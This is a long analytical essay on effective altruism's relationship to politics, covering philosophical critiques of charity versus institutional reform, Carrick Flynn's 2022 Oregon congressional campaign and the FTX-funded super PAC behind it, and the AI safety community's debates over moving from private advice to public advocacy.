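Emily Clough (2015) argued in *Effective altruism's political blind spot* that charities working alongside state services can weaken democratic accountability and leave the poorest with worse services. For example, a charity might open a good free clinic in a district with a bad public one. Patients who can reach the new clinic would stop complaining about the old one, some of the nurses would move across for better pay, and the ministry would find the public clinic's budget easy to cut. A randomised trial of the charity's patients would record their better health but miss the harm to everyone else.

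In 2016, GiveWell wrote that it had "little sense" of how far donations to the Against Malaria Foundation displaced government money. Lechterman thinks it should have taken the risk more seriously. But this is a criticism of GiveWell's research, which effective altruists could easily accept. If every $100 of donated nets led a government to spend $20 less on health, an evaluator could deduct the loss and compare the charity with others again. Lost public pressure on a government is harder to express in dollars, but it is still a consequence of the gift. Clough herself recommended broader evidence and support for groups that hold governments to account, and effective altruists can readily fund such groups.

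### How much good does reform do?

Successful institutional reform can achieve far more than charity. Lechterman cites China's agricultural reforms, which economists credit with lifting 800 million people out of poverty since the early 1980s. He also cites the philosopher Thomas Pogge, who estimates that unfair global rules cost the world's poor nearly $1 trillion a year. Private donors in rich countries sent only $64 billion to developing countries in 2014. Good institutions also tend to sustain themselves, so they benefit later generations, whom effective altruists generally value as much as people alive today. Lechterman concludes that effective altruists should, by their own logic, make institutional reform their main strategy, even if most attempts fail.

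These figures show what reform can achieve, but not how much a donor adds to its chances. The Chinese government carried out China's reforms. If a reform would lift 10 million people out of poverty, a gift that raises its chance of success by one in a million lifts ten people on average, while one that raises it by one in a billion lifts 0.01 people. Lechterman doesn't show which probability is closer to the truth.

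He also weakens his case by reporting the philosopher Mathias Risse's view that outsiders can't import the conditions for a country's development, and can often offer only analysis, training or technical advice. If Risse is right, foreigners have as little reason to fund political campaigns in poor countries as to fund health programmes there. The argument for reform is stronger for rules that rich countries help to make, such as farm subsidies, drug patents and the trade rules that let dictators sell their countries' oil. Citizens of rich countries can try to change those rules at home.

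Brian Berkey (2017) gives a more general reply in *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*. If the evidence shows that reform does the most good, effective altruists should work for reform, and Berkey says that nothing in their core commitments prevents them from giving it most of their time and money. A critic who believes that reform does more good therefore disagrees with them about the facts, not about principles. To disagree about principles, the critic would have to say that people should pursue reform even when other work would do more good, and Berkey finds this implausible. When Knowledge at Wharton interviewed Berkey, it asked whether a doctor should treat a wounded soldier instead of just protesting against the war. The comparison works because one doctor's protest is unlikely to end a war, but a doctor who could end it with a telephone call should do so.

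Berkey admits that effective altruists can't dismiss a reform merely because it will probably fail, since many of them fund attempts to prevent human extinction that will probably make no difference. Srinivasan ridicules calculations about extinction, and Berkey suspects that many critics share her view. He can't see what principle would lead them to accept a low chance of success for a reform but not for preventing a catastrophe.

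### When one person's effort achieves nothing

A central objection in Crooked Timber's *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism* (2024) is that individuals generally can't change institutions on their own, because that takes collective action. Srinivasan had made a similar point, that effective altruists calculate as if everyone else will carry on as before.

The neglectedness test favours the first dollars spent on a problem over later ones. *Summary of my academic paper "Effective Altruism and Systemic Change"* argues that the returns to systemic change may instead increase as more resources arrive. For example, if a ballot measure needs 400,000 signatures, the first 100,000 achieve nothing on their own. Donors who judged the campaign by its early results would leave too soon, and donors who avoided crowded causes would stay away just as it neared its target.

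Effective altruists can accept this too. A large foundation can pay for the whole petition, while a small donor can estimate the chance that others will finish it. But a donor can't assume that others will join in because they ought to. Freiman (2025), in *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?*, considers the philosopher Brian Leiter's argument that individuals should pursue institutional reform rather than give privately. Freiman calls the argument broadly rule-consequentialist, meaning that people should follow whichever rule would have the best results if people generally followed it. A million campaigners might change a law, but someone who knows that only ten will turn up may do more good elsewhere. Berkey likewise denies that a person should always do her share of a collective duty regardless of what others are likely to do.

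If everyone reasoned this way and waited, no movement would start. But somebody can organise one, and an effective altruist can estimate the value of doing so as she would for anything else. The likely mistake is to count only her own vote or donation and leave out the people she would bring in.

### What researchers can measure

MacAskill's book describes how he helped an Oxford student decide whether to enter politics. He noted that about one in thirty politically ambitious students on her course had become members of Parliament, estimated the resources that an MP controls, and valued her attempt at £8 million. Srinivasan asks what number he would give to becoming an anti-capitalist revolutionary. She thinks that such calculations become less useful as problems become more political, so that effective altruists end up relying on common sense like everyone else. But she grants that they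 have no principled reason to exclude revolution, or to leave justice and dignity out of their calculations.

Lechterman explains how a preference for good evidence can become a bias toward small projects. Researchers can randomly choose which villages receive bed nets, but they can't randomly assign people to countries with different health systems. As late as 2018, each of GiveWell's top recommendations relied heavily on randomised trials.

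He expects the bias to follow effective altruists into politics. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired much of the movement, praised an Oxfam campaign that persuaded Ghana's government to spend oil money on small farmers. Singer compared the campaign's cost with the increase in farm spending and estimated a one-year return of 580%. Lechterman replies that the government could reverse the policy in its next budget, and that a smaller gain might be worth more if it lasted. A failed campaign might also have helped establish that a country's people have a right to its oil wealth. And Oxfam had spent decades building the reputation and local partnerships that made the campaign possible, which it couldn't have done if its donors had demanded a return on every campaign.

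Lechterman supports this by citing the political scientist Steven Teles, who argues that American conservative funders gained an advantage from the 1970s to the 2000s by building organisations and leaving them alone, while liberal funders insisted on measurable results. This is suggestive, but conservatives may have succeeded for other reasons, and patient donors also pay for organisations that never achieve anything. A foundation could learn more by giving some grantees ten years of unrestricted money and others the usual short grants, then comparing what they achieved. Lechterman accepts that effective altruism's official commitments don't prevent such an approach.

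Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours answered the general complaint in a July 2015 post called "Effective Altruists Love Systemic Change". He called the complaint bizarre, since people who want to do the most good have no reason to exclude changes in the law. He listed members who worked on immigration, criminal justice and factory farming, and named reforms he found promising, including a price on greenhouse gases and tighter rules for banks. He said the movement had begun with malaria nets because it could gain experience where the evidence was strongest.

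This shows that effective altruists were open to reform, but not that they gave it enough attention. Giving What We Can, one of the movement's oldest organisations, acknowledged on its blog that systemic change was "less prominent" in their discussions. Wiblin also wrote that he preferred gradual improvements to sudden upheavals and wanted to keep a mostly market-driven economy. Someone who thinks capitalism causes poverty is unlikely to accept better bank regulation as an answer.

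Some philosophers object to the method itself. *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021), an essay in Radical Philosophy, argues that consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, make assumptions about moral knowledge that restrict what can count as a value. Srinivasan similarly doubts that people should make moral decisions from an impersonal point of view. Effective altruists can't answer these objections by adding more factors to their calculations, because they would have to give up comparing causes impartially, which is the basis of the movement.

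### Who gave donors the right to decide?

In Lechterman's account, a rich foreigner who pays for a village's medicine has power over the village even if he never misuses it. He decides what to provide, to whom and for how long, and he can leave when a charity evaluator changes its ranking. Lechterman compares this to life under a kind despot, whose subjects may be comfortable but depend on his goodwill. He cites interviews with 60,000 people in 50 countries for the World Bank's *Voices of the Poor*, in which people in severe poverty tended to stress powerlessness, shame and humiliation more than physical discomfort.

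Srinivasan wants effective altruists to confront power, but they would do so mainly with money, which also troubles Lechterman. He compares donors who pay to win a public argument to a man who shouts down his opponents at a town meeting, since neither a loud voice nor a large income makes an opinion more credible. His example is American school reform, where from the late 1990s the Gates, Broad and Walton foundations and others promoted competition and performance measures in public schools. Surveys found that ordinary people supported such policies much less than the wealthy did, but ordinary people had no comparable organisations to speak for them. This unequal influence is the "political problem" of Lechterman's title. Donors who turn from aid to advocacy because aid gave them too much power over others may gain the same kind of power through advocacy.

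He suggests three remedies. Donors can treat an aid programme as a trial and hand it over to local authorities if the people affected approve. They can help poor people to campaign for themselves, although foreign money may discredit a local movement and local elites may take it over. Or they can campaign only to counteract another powerful group, such as tobacco companies advertising in poor countries. Effective altruists could adopt all of these, but the last needs an independent check, because most campaigners believe their opponents are the powerful ones.

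One of Lechterman's arguments does conflict with effective altruist principles. He argues that if rich people's wealth comes partly from injustice, they owe that part to the victims, and a debtor may not choose who receives the money or attach conditions to it. An effective altruist would still want to send it where it did the most good. Suppose a donor owes $1,000 to a community that her country exploited, but could save more lives with the money in another, equally poor place. On the debt view she must pay the community, and an effective altruist who agreed would have accepted a limit on doing the most good. To apply the idea, though, donors would need to know how much they owe and to whom. Lechterman thinks very little of the wealth of the global rich is clearly theirs, but he does not work out who should be paid what.

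### Reformers who were confident and wrong

*Beware Systemic Change* (2015), a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex, is partly a reply to Srinivasan. Alexander said he was not affiliated with the organised movement and believed its leaders when they said they supported systemic change, but he was worried about it himself. He wrote that healing the sick is a struggle of "man versus nature", because nobody is on the side of the disease, while a campaign for a higher minimum wage is "man versus man", because many people think it would do harm.

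He argues through two invented characters, Alice, who favours political work, and Bob, who fears it. Alice says that intelligent people who study the evidence should choose the right side more often than not. Bob answers that everyone else in politics is also trying to be right, just as everyone in the stock market is trying to pick good shares. He adds that in the 1920s, educated people who believed in science, including George Bernard Shaw and H. G. Wells, admired the Soviet Union, and that many such people also supported eugenics. Friedrich Engels took a job he disliked in Manchester to support Karl Marx, an early case of earning to give. Bob thinks this eventually led to mass murder on a global scale.

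Bob chose his examples because they turned out badly, so they don't show how often confident reformers are wrong. The people who campaigned against slavery and for women's right to vote were confident too. For a fair test, historians could list every reform that educated campaigners demanded in, say, 1900, without looking at what happened next, and then count how many did good. They would also need to check how often confident opponents of those reforms were right, since keeping a bad law can do as much damage as passing one.

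Bob answers such a count by arguing that there are more ways to break a system than to improve it, so a single disaster can outweigh hundreds of modest successes. If 999 reformers each do one unit of good and the thousandth does 2,000 units of harm, the group does harm overall, although almost all its members were right. The arithmetic is correct, but it also applies to rare successes such as China's agricultural reforms, which could outweigh a great many failures. The danger also depends on the kind of reform. A revolution can cause a famine, but a limit on lead in spices almost certainly can't, and officials can repeal it if it fails.

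Alice makes this point when she proposes sticking to changes with fairly predictable effects. Bob doubts that effective altruists are humble enough to do so, and complains about friends who share internet jokes about how stupid opponents of open borders are. The jokes are evidence of arrogance, but a group could reduce the risk by starting with small trials and reversible laws. After reading the comments on his post, Alexander added a note saying he was no longer sure he agreed with this part of it.

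Alexander was more confident about the second part, about the movement itself, though he thought other benefits might outweigh the harm. Like some later writers on the EA Forum, he expected that taking sides on issues such as immigration would put off potential members. He recalled a quarrel over whether an effective altruist conference should serve meat, in which several people threatened to leave. He also feared that if the movement became political, it would turn into another think tank and lose its simple message about giving. These concerns don't apply to a researcher who quietly advises a ministry on lead exposure.

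### What the funders paid for

By the time of these exchanges, effective altruism's largest funder was already paying for policy work. GiveWell had created the Open Philanthropy Project, now Coefficient Giving, in large part to study advocacy in the United States. Its early US programmes covered criminal justice, immigration, land use and macroeconomic policy. Berkey notes that this work can count as effective altruism under his definition, which supports his claim that the principles allow reform.

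The programmes had mixed results. The land-use grants supported housing campaigns that Coefficient Giving counts among its successes. In macroeconomics, Open Philanthropy supported the Fed Up campaign, which urged the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to give more weight to jobs. The bank moved in that direction in 2020, but high inflation followed, and economists disagree about how much the new approach contributed. Even when campaigners get the policy they wanted, they may not know for years whether it did good.

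In 2019, Open Philanthropy said that GiveWell's top charities were becoming harder for its other work to beat. Two years later it turned its criminal justice programme into a separate organisation, Just Impact, and gave it an initial $50 million. Open Philanthropy had spent years on reform before it made the comparison, so it can't have excluded reform in advance, though a critic could see the change as a return to the old preference for malaria nets.

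Effective altruists have also funded campaigns aimed directly at voters. In 2018, their money helped campaigners in California win about 63% of the vote for Proposition 12, the law the Supreme Court later upheld, which set minimum space for hens, breeding pigs and calves raised for veal. The measure was "man versus man" in Alexander's sense, since a large industry fought it. Lechterman's worry about rich donors applies only partly, because the public made the final decision, although the donors' money affected what voters heard beforehand. Animal Charity Evaluators, the movement's main evaluator of animal charities, has since recommended legal and legislative work as a high priority.

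This record makes it hard to argue that effective altruists avoided policy. They advised officials, lobbied and even fought ballot campaigns while "politics is the mind-killer" was a common saying among them. They were much more reluctant to support candidates and parties. A narrower version of Srinivasan's objection still holds, because most of the reforms they funded would improve existing institutions and leave the distribution of power much as it was. *Effective Altruism Is Infiltrating UK Politics and It's Time We Woke Up*, a hostile article in the British left-wing outlet Novara Media, also says that effective altruists began with criminal justice and "jobs-first economic policies", and only later funded election campaigns and ran for office themselves, as Carrick Flynn did in Oregon in 2022.

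## What happened when effective altruists backed a candidate in 2022?

In early 2022, Carrick Flynn entered the Democratic primary for Oregon's 6th congressional district, a new seat southwest of Portland. He ran mainly to get Congress to prepare for the next pandemic. Flynn had grown up poor in rural Oregon, studied law at Yale, worked in international development in India, Liberia and elsewhere, and helped found the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford. He had moved back to Oregon in 2020 and had never run for office. Effective altruists who normally kept away from elections gave him money and volunteered for him, largely because they knew him as a fellow effective altruist.

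### The case for a $5,800 donation

The main appeal for money was *The best $5,800 I've ever donated to pandemic prevention*, an EA Forum post by a close friend of Flynn's. The friend led grantmaking on pandemics at Open Philanthropy but wrote in a personal capacity. At the time, one person could give a candidate $2,900 for the primary and another $2,900 for the general election.

The friend estimated that if the campaign reached its $1 million target at once, Flynn would save about 250 hours of fundraising calls, which would raise his chance of winning by 2 percentage points. At that rate, donors were paying $50 million per seat ($1 million ÷ 0.02). The Biden administration had proposed spending $65 billion on preventing pandemics, and Congress had funded almost none of it. If electing Flynn raised the chance of such a plan by even 1 in 500, it would add $130 million of spending on average.

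The friend admitted that $65 billion would do less good per dollar than a smaller sum, though probably by no more than a factor of ten. A tenfold discount would reduce the $130 million to $13 million, well below the $50 million price. To justify that price, a donor therefore had to expect more from Flynn than a 1-in-500 chance of passing one plan. The friend did expect more, noting that Congress spends trillions of dollars a year.

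Readers' estimates of Flynn's chance of winning ranged from about 5% to 40%. One reader objected that the post broke the Forum's rule on candidates, and the moderators moved it to Personal Blog about a day later. Well-known members announced in the comments that they had given the maximum donation, and volunteers urged their friends to help in Oregon. One member later estimated that individual effective altruists gave about $900,000 in all. Some donors checked the campaign first. In a comment on *Choosing causes re Flynn for Oregon*, one donor described talking to two members of Flynn's team and reading about the district, but had not estimated how much each dollar would raise his chances.

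Hardly any of the money came from the people Flynn hoped to represent. Carol Greenough, a Democratic organiser in the district, searched federal records and found about 450 contributions from outside Oregon, but fewer than ten from Oregonians not related to Flynn. His rival Andrea Salinas, a state representative, had received over 750 from Oregonians. Greenough gave these figures in a comment on Daniel_Eth's *Some potential lessons from Carrick's Congressional bid* (2022), the main post-mortem on the EA Forum.

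### Eleven million dollars from one super PAC

Protect Our Future, a super PAC funded mostly by FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried, spent more than ten times as much as these donors gave. ProPublica's *Protect Our Future Pac Independent Expenditures*, which draws on federal filings, lists $10,452,690 spent supporting Flynn and $935,705 opposing Salinas. The total, $11.39 million, roughly matches the press figure of about $11 million and was nearly half of what the PAC had spent on all its races by mid-August.

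House Majority PAC, which had close ties to House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, also spent about $1 million supporting Flynn, and a group called Justice Unites Us spent almost $850,000 on canvassers. After the election, Greenough reported from new filings that Bankman-Fried had given House Majority PAC $6 million shortly before it supported Flynn, and that Justice Unites Us had received all its money from Protect Our Future. Voters could not have learned this from the filings before the election.

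House Majority PAC normally supports Democrats against Republicans, so backing one Democrat over others in a primary angered the party. OPB (2022), Oregon's public broadcaster, published a joint statement in which six of Flynn's rivals, including the cryptocurrency investor Cody Reynolds, condemned the decision. Senator Jeff Merkley called the PAC's intervention "flat-out wrong", according to Willamette Week's *Candidates for Oregon's New Congressional Seat Agree on One Thing* (2022). One rival, Matt West, asked the Federal Election Commission to investigate whether Flynn's campaign had illegally supplied Protect Our Future with footage for an advertisement. The campaign denied doing so, and its spokesman told Michigan Public (2022) that Flynn and Bankman-Fried had never met.

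The local newspaper Willamette Week also reported in *Carrick Flynn, Crypto-Backed Candidate in New Congressional District, Has Rarely Voted* (2022) that Flynn had voted in only two of the past 30 elections. Greenough recalled that an hour of television often contained three advertisements for him, yet voters kept asking her what he had done. His website claimed that he had "directed a billion dollars to health programs" but did not explain how. On social media, people complained of getting his flyers several times a week. In an early May poll, he trailed Salinas by only 14% to 18%, but 26% of voters viewed him unfavourably, compared with 7% for her.

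Protect Our Future reported its first spending against Salinas on 11 May, six days before the election. One advertisement called her a drug company lobbyist. Forum member Lukas Finnveden found that the source cited for this claim described her as a lobbyist for public employee unions. One of her eleven clients in 2014 was apparently a drug-benefits company, which gave her campaign $250 four years later. Finnveden called the advertisement "very misleading", and several members who had supported Flynn agreed. One guessed that hired consultants had followed their usual practice without supervision.

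The result on 17 May was not close:

| Candidate | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Andrea Salinas | 26,101 | 37.0% |
| Carrick Flynn | 13,052 | 18.5% |
| Cody Reynolds | 7,951 | 11.3% |
| Loretta Smith | 7,064 | 10.0% |
| Five others | 16,303 | 23.1% |

Flynn conceded that night and offered to knock on doors for Salinas, according to Willamette Week's *Crypto-Backed Oregon Congressional Candidate Loses to Andrea Salinas* (2022). In *To those who contributed to Carrick Flynn in Oregon CD-6*, a Forum member asked Flynn's donors to help Salinas too, arguing that their money had made her more likely to lose to a Republican. Salinas won the seat in November.

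Protect Our Future spent about $800 in support of Flynn for each vote he received. Even if nobody would have voted for him without the PAC, that is near the top of the range of $100 to $1,000 per extra vote that 80,000 Hours had cited for television advertising.

### What members learned about candidates

Daniel_Eth drew seven mostly hopeful lessons. He noted that Flynn had come second of nine despite having few local connections, little practice as a speaker and a poor voting record, and he thought a better-prepared candidate could avoid all these weaknesses. He advised potential candidates to hold local office first and vote in every election. He also observed that recent ties mattered more than old ones, since voters treated Flynn, who had grown up nearby, as an outsider but did not mind that his rivals came from elsewhere.

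He also guessed that more than 30% of American effective altruists would have at least a 20% chance of reaching Congress if they devoted themselves to a community and practised speaking. As another member pointed out, that guess is far too optimistic to base on a candidate who got half as many votes as the winner.

A commenter called _pk agreed with most of the advice but objected to treating it as a matter of appearances. Someone who has lived in a district for years knows its problems and whom to call about them, and someone who has served on a local council knows how committees work. Voters who ask for this experience are checking whether the candidate can do the job. Flynn's supporters had concentrated on pandemics, but his constituents would also have needed help with housing, schools and wildfires.

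Greenough thought the donors would have done more for pandemic prevention by approaching Salinas. Drawing on her experience of lobbying, mostly at state level, she said that new members achieve little until they gain some power, whereas committee chairs control the agenda and will listen to a reliable source of information. One member doubted that lobbying Salinas would have had the same expected benefit, and nobody had figures to compare the two, though the donors could have lobbied whoever won.

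### What they learned about money

Members disagreed about whether the amount of money itself had hurt Flynn. Daniel_Eth blamed the link with cryptocurrency, which Democratic voters disliked, and Flynn's lack of a record to reassure them. Bankman-Fried had also spent $1 million or $2 million on each of several more experienced candidates. Their opponents also called them tools of crypto, but with little effect, and Daniel_Eth doubted that voters would react very differently to $10 million than to $2 million.

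Joseph Richardson replied that the amount relative to other candidates might matter. Flynn had by far the most outside support, nearly all of it traceable to one man, and this had made the race national news. Other members added that money stops helping a candidate once it becomes the main thing people know about him.

The comparison with other candidates is weak evidence for either side. Protect Our Future spent about $1.9 million on Lucy McBath of Georgia and about $1 million on Shontel Brown of Ohio, but both were already in Congress and might well have won without the PAC.

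The journalist Matthew Yglesias thought that Flynn had mostly been unlucky in his opponent, because Salinas was the only good chance that year for BOLD PAC, which supports Hispanic Democrats, to add a member to the House. Against someone else, Flynn might not have faced spending to counter his own side's. _pk replied that House Majority PAC first spent money for Flynn on 12 April, his rivals protested, and BOLD PAC first spent money for Salinas on 21 April. On this account, Flynn's backers had provoked the opposing spending that Yglesias attributed to bad luck.

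The dates fit _pk's account but do not prove it, since BOLD PAC may have planned to help Salinas anyway. In any case, BOLD PAC spent only $1 million to $1.5 million, while the other side had spent over $12 million, so it is hard to believe that BOLD PAC's money turned a narrow contest into a two-to-one defeat.

### Why donors kept their doubts to themselves

Daniel_Eth's seventh lesson was that politics had somewhat weakened effective altruists' reasoning. Near the end of the campaign, he saw some of them argue that the race would be very close because a betting market gave Flynn and Salinas about a 50% chance each. But a 50% chance of winning doesn't mean the margin will be small. The market price would be the same whether the result was likely to fall within 500 votes either way or within 10,000, although one more vote would be about twenty times as likely to change the result in the first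 case. Daniel_Eth thought most of those who made this mistake would have avoided it on another subject.

Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind LessWrong, had foreseen a related problem when the fundraising post appeared. He thought that critics of Flynn would be "pretty severely socially punished", so readers would see mostly favourable evidence. He also disliked the top comment, in which Ryan Carey asked people to think twice before writing about the race because local journalists might pick up what they wrote. Carey replied that he was asking for tact and did not want to silence disagreement. Habryka also doubted the post's claim that Flynn had potentially saved thousands of lives in India, but he and Flynn's friend later went through some of the documents and agreed that the claim had enough support.

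After the election, michaelchen, who had donated the maximum to Flynn and made calls for him, confirmed part of Habryka's prediction. Michaelchen had noticed the hostile press, the lack of local donors and the shortage of volunteers, but said nothing in case it hurt Flynn's chances. He had also noticed that a late appeal for volunteers cited the poll showing Flynn four points behind but omitted how many voters disliked him. LessWrong moderator Raemon later described his unease about having donated to Flynn.

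Aaron Gertler, the former Forum moderator, doubted that many people had censored themselves. He thought members would have welcomed a well-argued post against donating, but that no one person had the time, arguments and motive to write it. When he asked to hear from anyone who had kept quiet out of fear, one person said fear had been part of the reason, and he then took the possibility of self-censorship more seriously. Another member recalled that people who opposed the donations had been quite loud about it. So there is good evidence that some donors hid their doubts, but very little about how many did.

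The silence can be explained without tribal instincts, because a donor who publicly doubts a candidate gives his opponents something to quote. Public doubts about a malaria charity don't stop its nets from working. Supporters of a candidate therefore have a good reason to say nothing, and new donors decide without hearing what earlier donors know. Michaelchen said he would have given an honest opinion to anyone who asked him privately, so part of the remedy is to ask. A small group with no role in the campaign could also collect such opinions and publish only its estimate of the candidate's chances. Ian David Moss had suggested in 2020 that effective altruists set up an organisation to vet candidates.

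Guarding Against Pandemics, a lobbying group that Bankman-Fried's brother Gabriel ran, was already doing something close to this. It was supporting a list of candidates, many of whom had political experience and little connection with effective altruism. David Manheim, who described the group's work from the inside, regretted that most effective altruists had not understood that Flynn was only one part of its plans. But the group depended on the same family as Protect Our Future, so it could not have judged Flynn independently.

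### What the collapse of FTX revealed

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, six months after the primary. US prosecutors soon charged Bankman-Fried with fraud and with breaking campaign-finance law. They accused him and his colleagues of using straw donors, people who give someone else's money in their own names. The practice hides the real donor and lets them exceed the limits on hard money. If the limit is $2,900, for example, someone with ten straw donors can put $29,000 into one candidate's primary campaign.

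In a memo quoted by Courthouse News, prosecutors said the money went from Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, into executives' personal accounts and then to campaigns. Some of it had come from FTX's customers. Nishad Singh, FTX's former engineering chief, confirmed the scheme in court in October 2023 (Fortune, 2023). Ryan Salame, another executive, gave mainly to Republicans. Bankman-Fried, known publicly as a Democratic donor, later claimed that he had given just as much to Republicans through dark money, according to Fortune (2023).

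Salame pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 90 months in prison. The Justice Department said that he and the others had made over 300 illegal contributions, worth tens of millions of dollars, partly to win over politicians who could pass laws favouring FTX or Bankman-Fried's "personal agenda". In its sentencing memo, the Justice Department (2024) put the illegal contributions at more than $100 million.

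No jury has decided whether Bankman-Fried himself broke campaign-finance law. A jury convicted him of fraud in November 2023, but prosecutors had left the campaign charge for a second trial because of the terms of his extradition from the Bahamas. According to Fortune (2024), that trial never took place. The main evidence against him on that charge is therefore his colleagues' sworn testimony and guilty pleas.

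Protect Our Future's support for Flynn differed from the straw donations because the press named Bankman-Fried as the group's main funder during the race. Voters could conclude that he was trying to buy influence, but they didn't know that he was taking customers' money. The prosecutors' account concerns Bankman-Fried's motives and does not show that Flynn wanted anything except the policies he campaigned on.

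FTX's collapse in November 2022 undermined two of Daniel_Eth's more optimistic lessons. He had written that bad press about a candidate or donor need not harm effective altruism, and that Flynn's link with crypto was weak in reality. In the comments that same day, Siebe Rozendal had warned that criticism of Bankman-Fried might stick to any effective altruist he funded later. After the collapse, that criticism spread to the whole movement. Oregon's voters knew much less about Bankman-Fried than his friends in the movement did, but they had been more suspicious of him and had more reason to be than they realized. Protect Our Future has reported no election spending in the 2026 cycle, according to ProPublica's *Protect Our Future Pac*.

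### What one lost race can show

Before the vote, the forecasting site Metaculus gave Flynn about a 30% chance of winning, so his loss was hardly a surprise. Suppose a sceptic had put his chance at 5%, and we thought the sceptic and the forecasters equally likely to be right. By Bayes' rule, the loss alone should raise our confidence in the sceptic only from 50% to 58%. The size of the defeat is stronger evidence, since a candidate who was nearly level should seldom lose by two to one.

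The expected cost of winning a seat this way depends heavily on how much the spending improved Flynn's chances. Nathan Young assumed that about $13 million had raised Flynn's chance in the primary from 5% to 30%, and that a Democratic nominee had an 80% chance in November, which works out to $65 million per seat. Carey thought in hindsight that Flynn's chance in the primary had been more like 10%, which would raise the cost to $325 million. Another member objected that the first $3 million had probably achieved most of the gain, so the rest achieved much less per dollar than the average suggests.

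One argument that effective altruists are bad at politics is that they could have known most of this beforehand. Matthew Dahlhausen said he had found most of Daniel_Eth's lessons in ten minutes by searching for advice on running for Congress. He accused the movement of ignoring knowledge until one of its own members rediscovered it. A defender of the campaign replied that its staff had surely consulted professionals, and that people learn more from running a campaign than from reading about one.

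A more charitable interpretation is that this was a first attempt with avoidable mistakes. Flynn was unknown in January and finished ahead of seven other candidates in May, and someone with the same views and several years in the state legislature would probably have done better. I find this plausible as an explanation of the candidate's result, but less convincing about the donors. Their problem was that members stopped telling one another what they could see, and a more experienced candidate would not have changed that.

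The race is strong evidence against choosing a member of the movement with no local record and buying him name recognition, but weak evidence about supporting established politicians or lobbying whoever wins. A fairer test of electoral giving would follow several candidates who had already held office, and would record forecasts and donors' private doubts in advance. The later campaign of Alex Bores, a sitting New York legislator, came closer to such a test.

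## How did AI safety move from quiet advice to public campaigning?

Flynn had run mainly on pandemics, and in 2022 people who worried about AI seldom asked voters for anything. They did technical research, took jobs at the companies building the most advanced systems, and advised officials in private. Four years later, some were giving speeches at protests outside those companies' offices, and others were testifying before the Senate about rogue AI.

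### Why the field kept quiet

Many people who feared advanced AI were friends or colleagues of the people building it. In August 2022, Scott Alexander compared this to a "fossil fuel community" in which oil companies and environmental activists went to the same parties (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2022). He pointed out that two of the biggest safety teams worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest companies advancing AI. Safety researchers there could hope to influence dangerous decisions before outsiders heard about them, but they might lose that access if their friends attacked the company in public. Criticism would also probably discourage the more careful companies most and leave the lead to reckless ones.

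People in the field also worried that publicity would speed up AI development, because someone who learns that a machine could give its owner enormous power may decide to build it first. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* gives the example of Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*, which warned a wide audience about the danger of AI and partly motivated the founding of OpenAI.

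Regulation seemed risky too, because officials would have to write rules for systems that nobody had built or understood. Campaigners also have to hold the attention of people who will never read a technical paper, so they may be tempted to exaggerate.

### "Would very quickly go insane"

These worries came up in an argument on LessWrong in November 2022, two days after Elmore asked on the EA Forum whether effective altruists should do politics at all. Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez had posted *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time*. They estimated that about 20% of alignment researchers were working to delay dangerous AI and recommended raising that to 40 to 60%. They argued that a delay gives more time to everyone working on the problem, including the best researchers, who they thought might be 50 to 100 times as valuable as the typical one. A mediocre researcher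 could therefore do more good by buying time for a brilliant one than by doing technical research.

Commenting on Akash's (2022) copy of the post on the EA Forum, Linch made a rough calculation that supported the opposite conclusion. Suppose that 300 people work on alignment and 30,000 work on making AI more capable. Someone who cancels out the work of one of the 30,000 for a year delays AI by 1/30,000 of a year. This gives the 300 alignment researchers a total of 300 ÷ 30,000, or 0.01, extra researcher-years. Doing alignment research herself would have added a full year, so to match that she would need to be 100 times better at causing delay than at research.

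The result depends on the assumption that each person can offset only one other, but a law or an agreement between companies can slow thousands of people at once. If a year of her work delayed the whole industry by a little over a day (1/300 of a year), she would break even. Larsen and colleagues had roughly estimated that an hour spent buying time would gain between 1.5 and 5 hours of research, but they were still revising that estimate.

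LessWrong's Oliver Habryka wrote the best-known reply. He predicted that a community that spent most of its time on something close to political advocacy "would very quickly go insane". He thought people would be tempted to lie or exaggerate to gain power, honest members would leave, and those who stayed would become confused about their own ideas. He was especially worried about young people who start persuading others before they have thought the questions through.

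He also expected much of the work to backfire, because telling people how powerful AI would be mostly made them want to help build it. He cited environmentalists, who had led the opposition to nuclear power, as an example of a movement achieving the opposite of its aims. He was critical of the quiet strategy too, as he thought that safety-minded people who joined AI companies to gain influence had mainly helped to build AI faster.

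One reader asked why they shouldn't sacrifice a little honesty to win power when the world was at stake, and return to full honesty afterwards. Habryka answered that people who give up some of their judgement care less about keeping the rest. The community also controlled billions of dollars, which would attract people who wanted to redirect the money. Members who no longer trusted one another's reasoning would be easier to manipulate. Another reader added that people prefer to give power to those they expect not to abuse it.

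Habryka thought that buying time might be the best thing he himself could do, but the thought of 10,000 people trying it frightened him. Larsen and colleagues hadn't proposed a mass campaign. Their main examples were conferences with AI companies, tests that might reveal dangerous behaviour in a model, and papers that made the risks more concrete. Habryka's prediction of insanity was a guess about what would happen if the community went much further. Researchers found a much milder effect among competitive debaters, whose beliefs shifted modestly.

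### Katja Grace asks why nobody is trying

The following month, in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) of the research group AI Impacts challenged all the reasons for restraint. She observed that people who thought AI might kill everyone were willing to try to design a perfectly good superintelligence, yet dismissed slowing AI down as too ambitious. She wanted them to judge both plans by the same standard. She was unsure whether any particular attempt to slow AI was wise, and argued mainly that people should think about it.

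Many of them assumed that nobody can hold back a valuable technology. Grace listed technologies that societies had held back, including human cloning, geoengineering and nuclear energy. US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year. The list shows that restraint is possible, but not that it is usually good, and some of her examples are cases of excessive caution. Even those examples suited her purpose, because someone who expects a technology to destroy the world should be glad to see it held back as effectively as those vaccines.

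She thought crude regulation was less of a problem than people feared. A regulator who wants to speed up a particular technology has to understand it, but ignorant rules slow things down all the time. This argument works for people who want delay of any kind, but not for someone who wants a specific rule, such as a requirement to make AI systems understandable. Habryka expected legislators to write that rule so badly that it would have the opposite effect.

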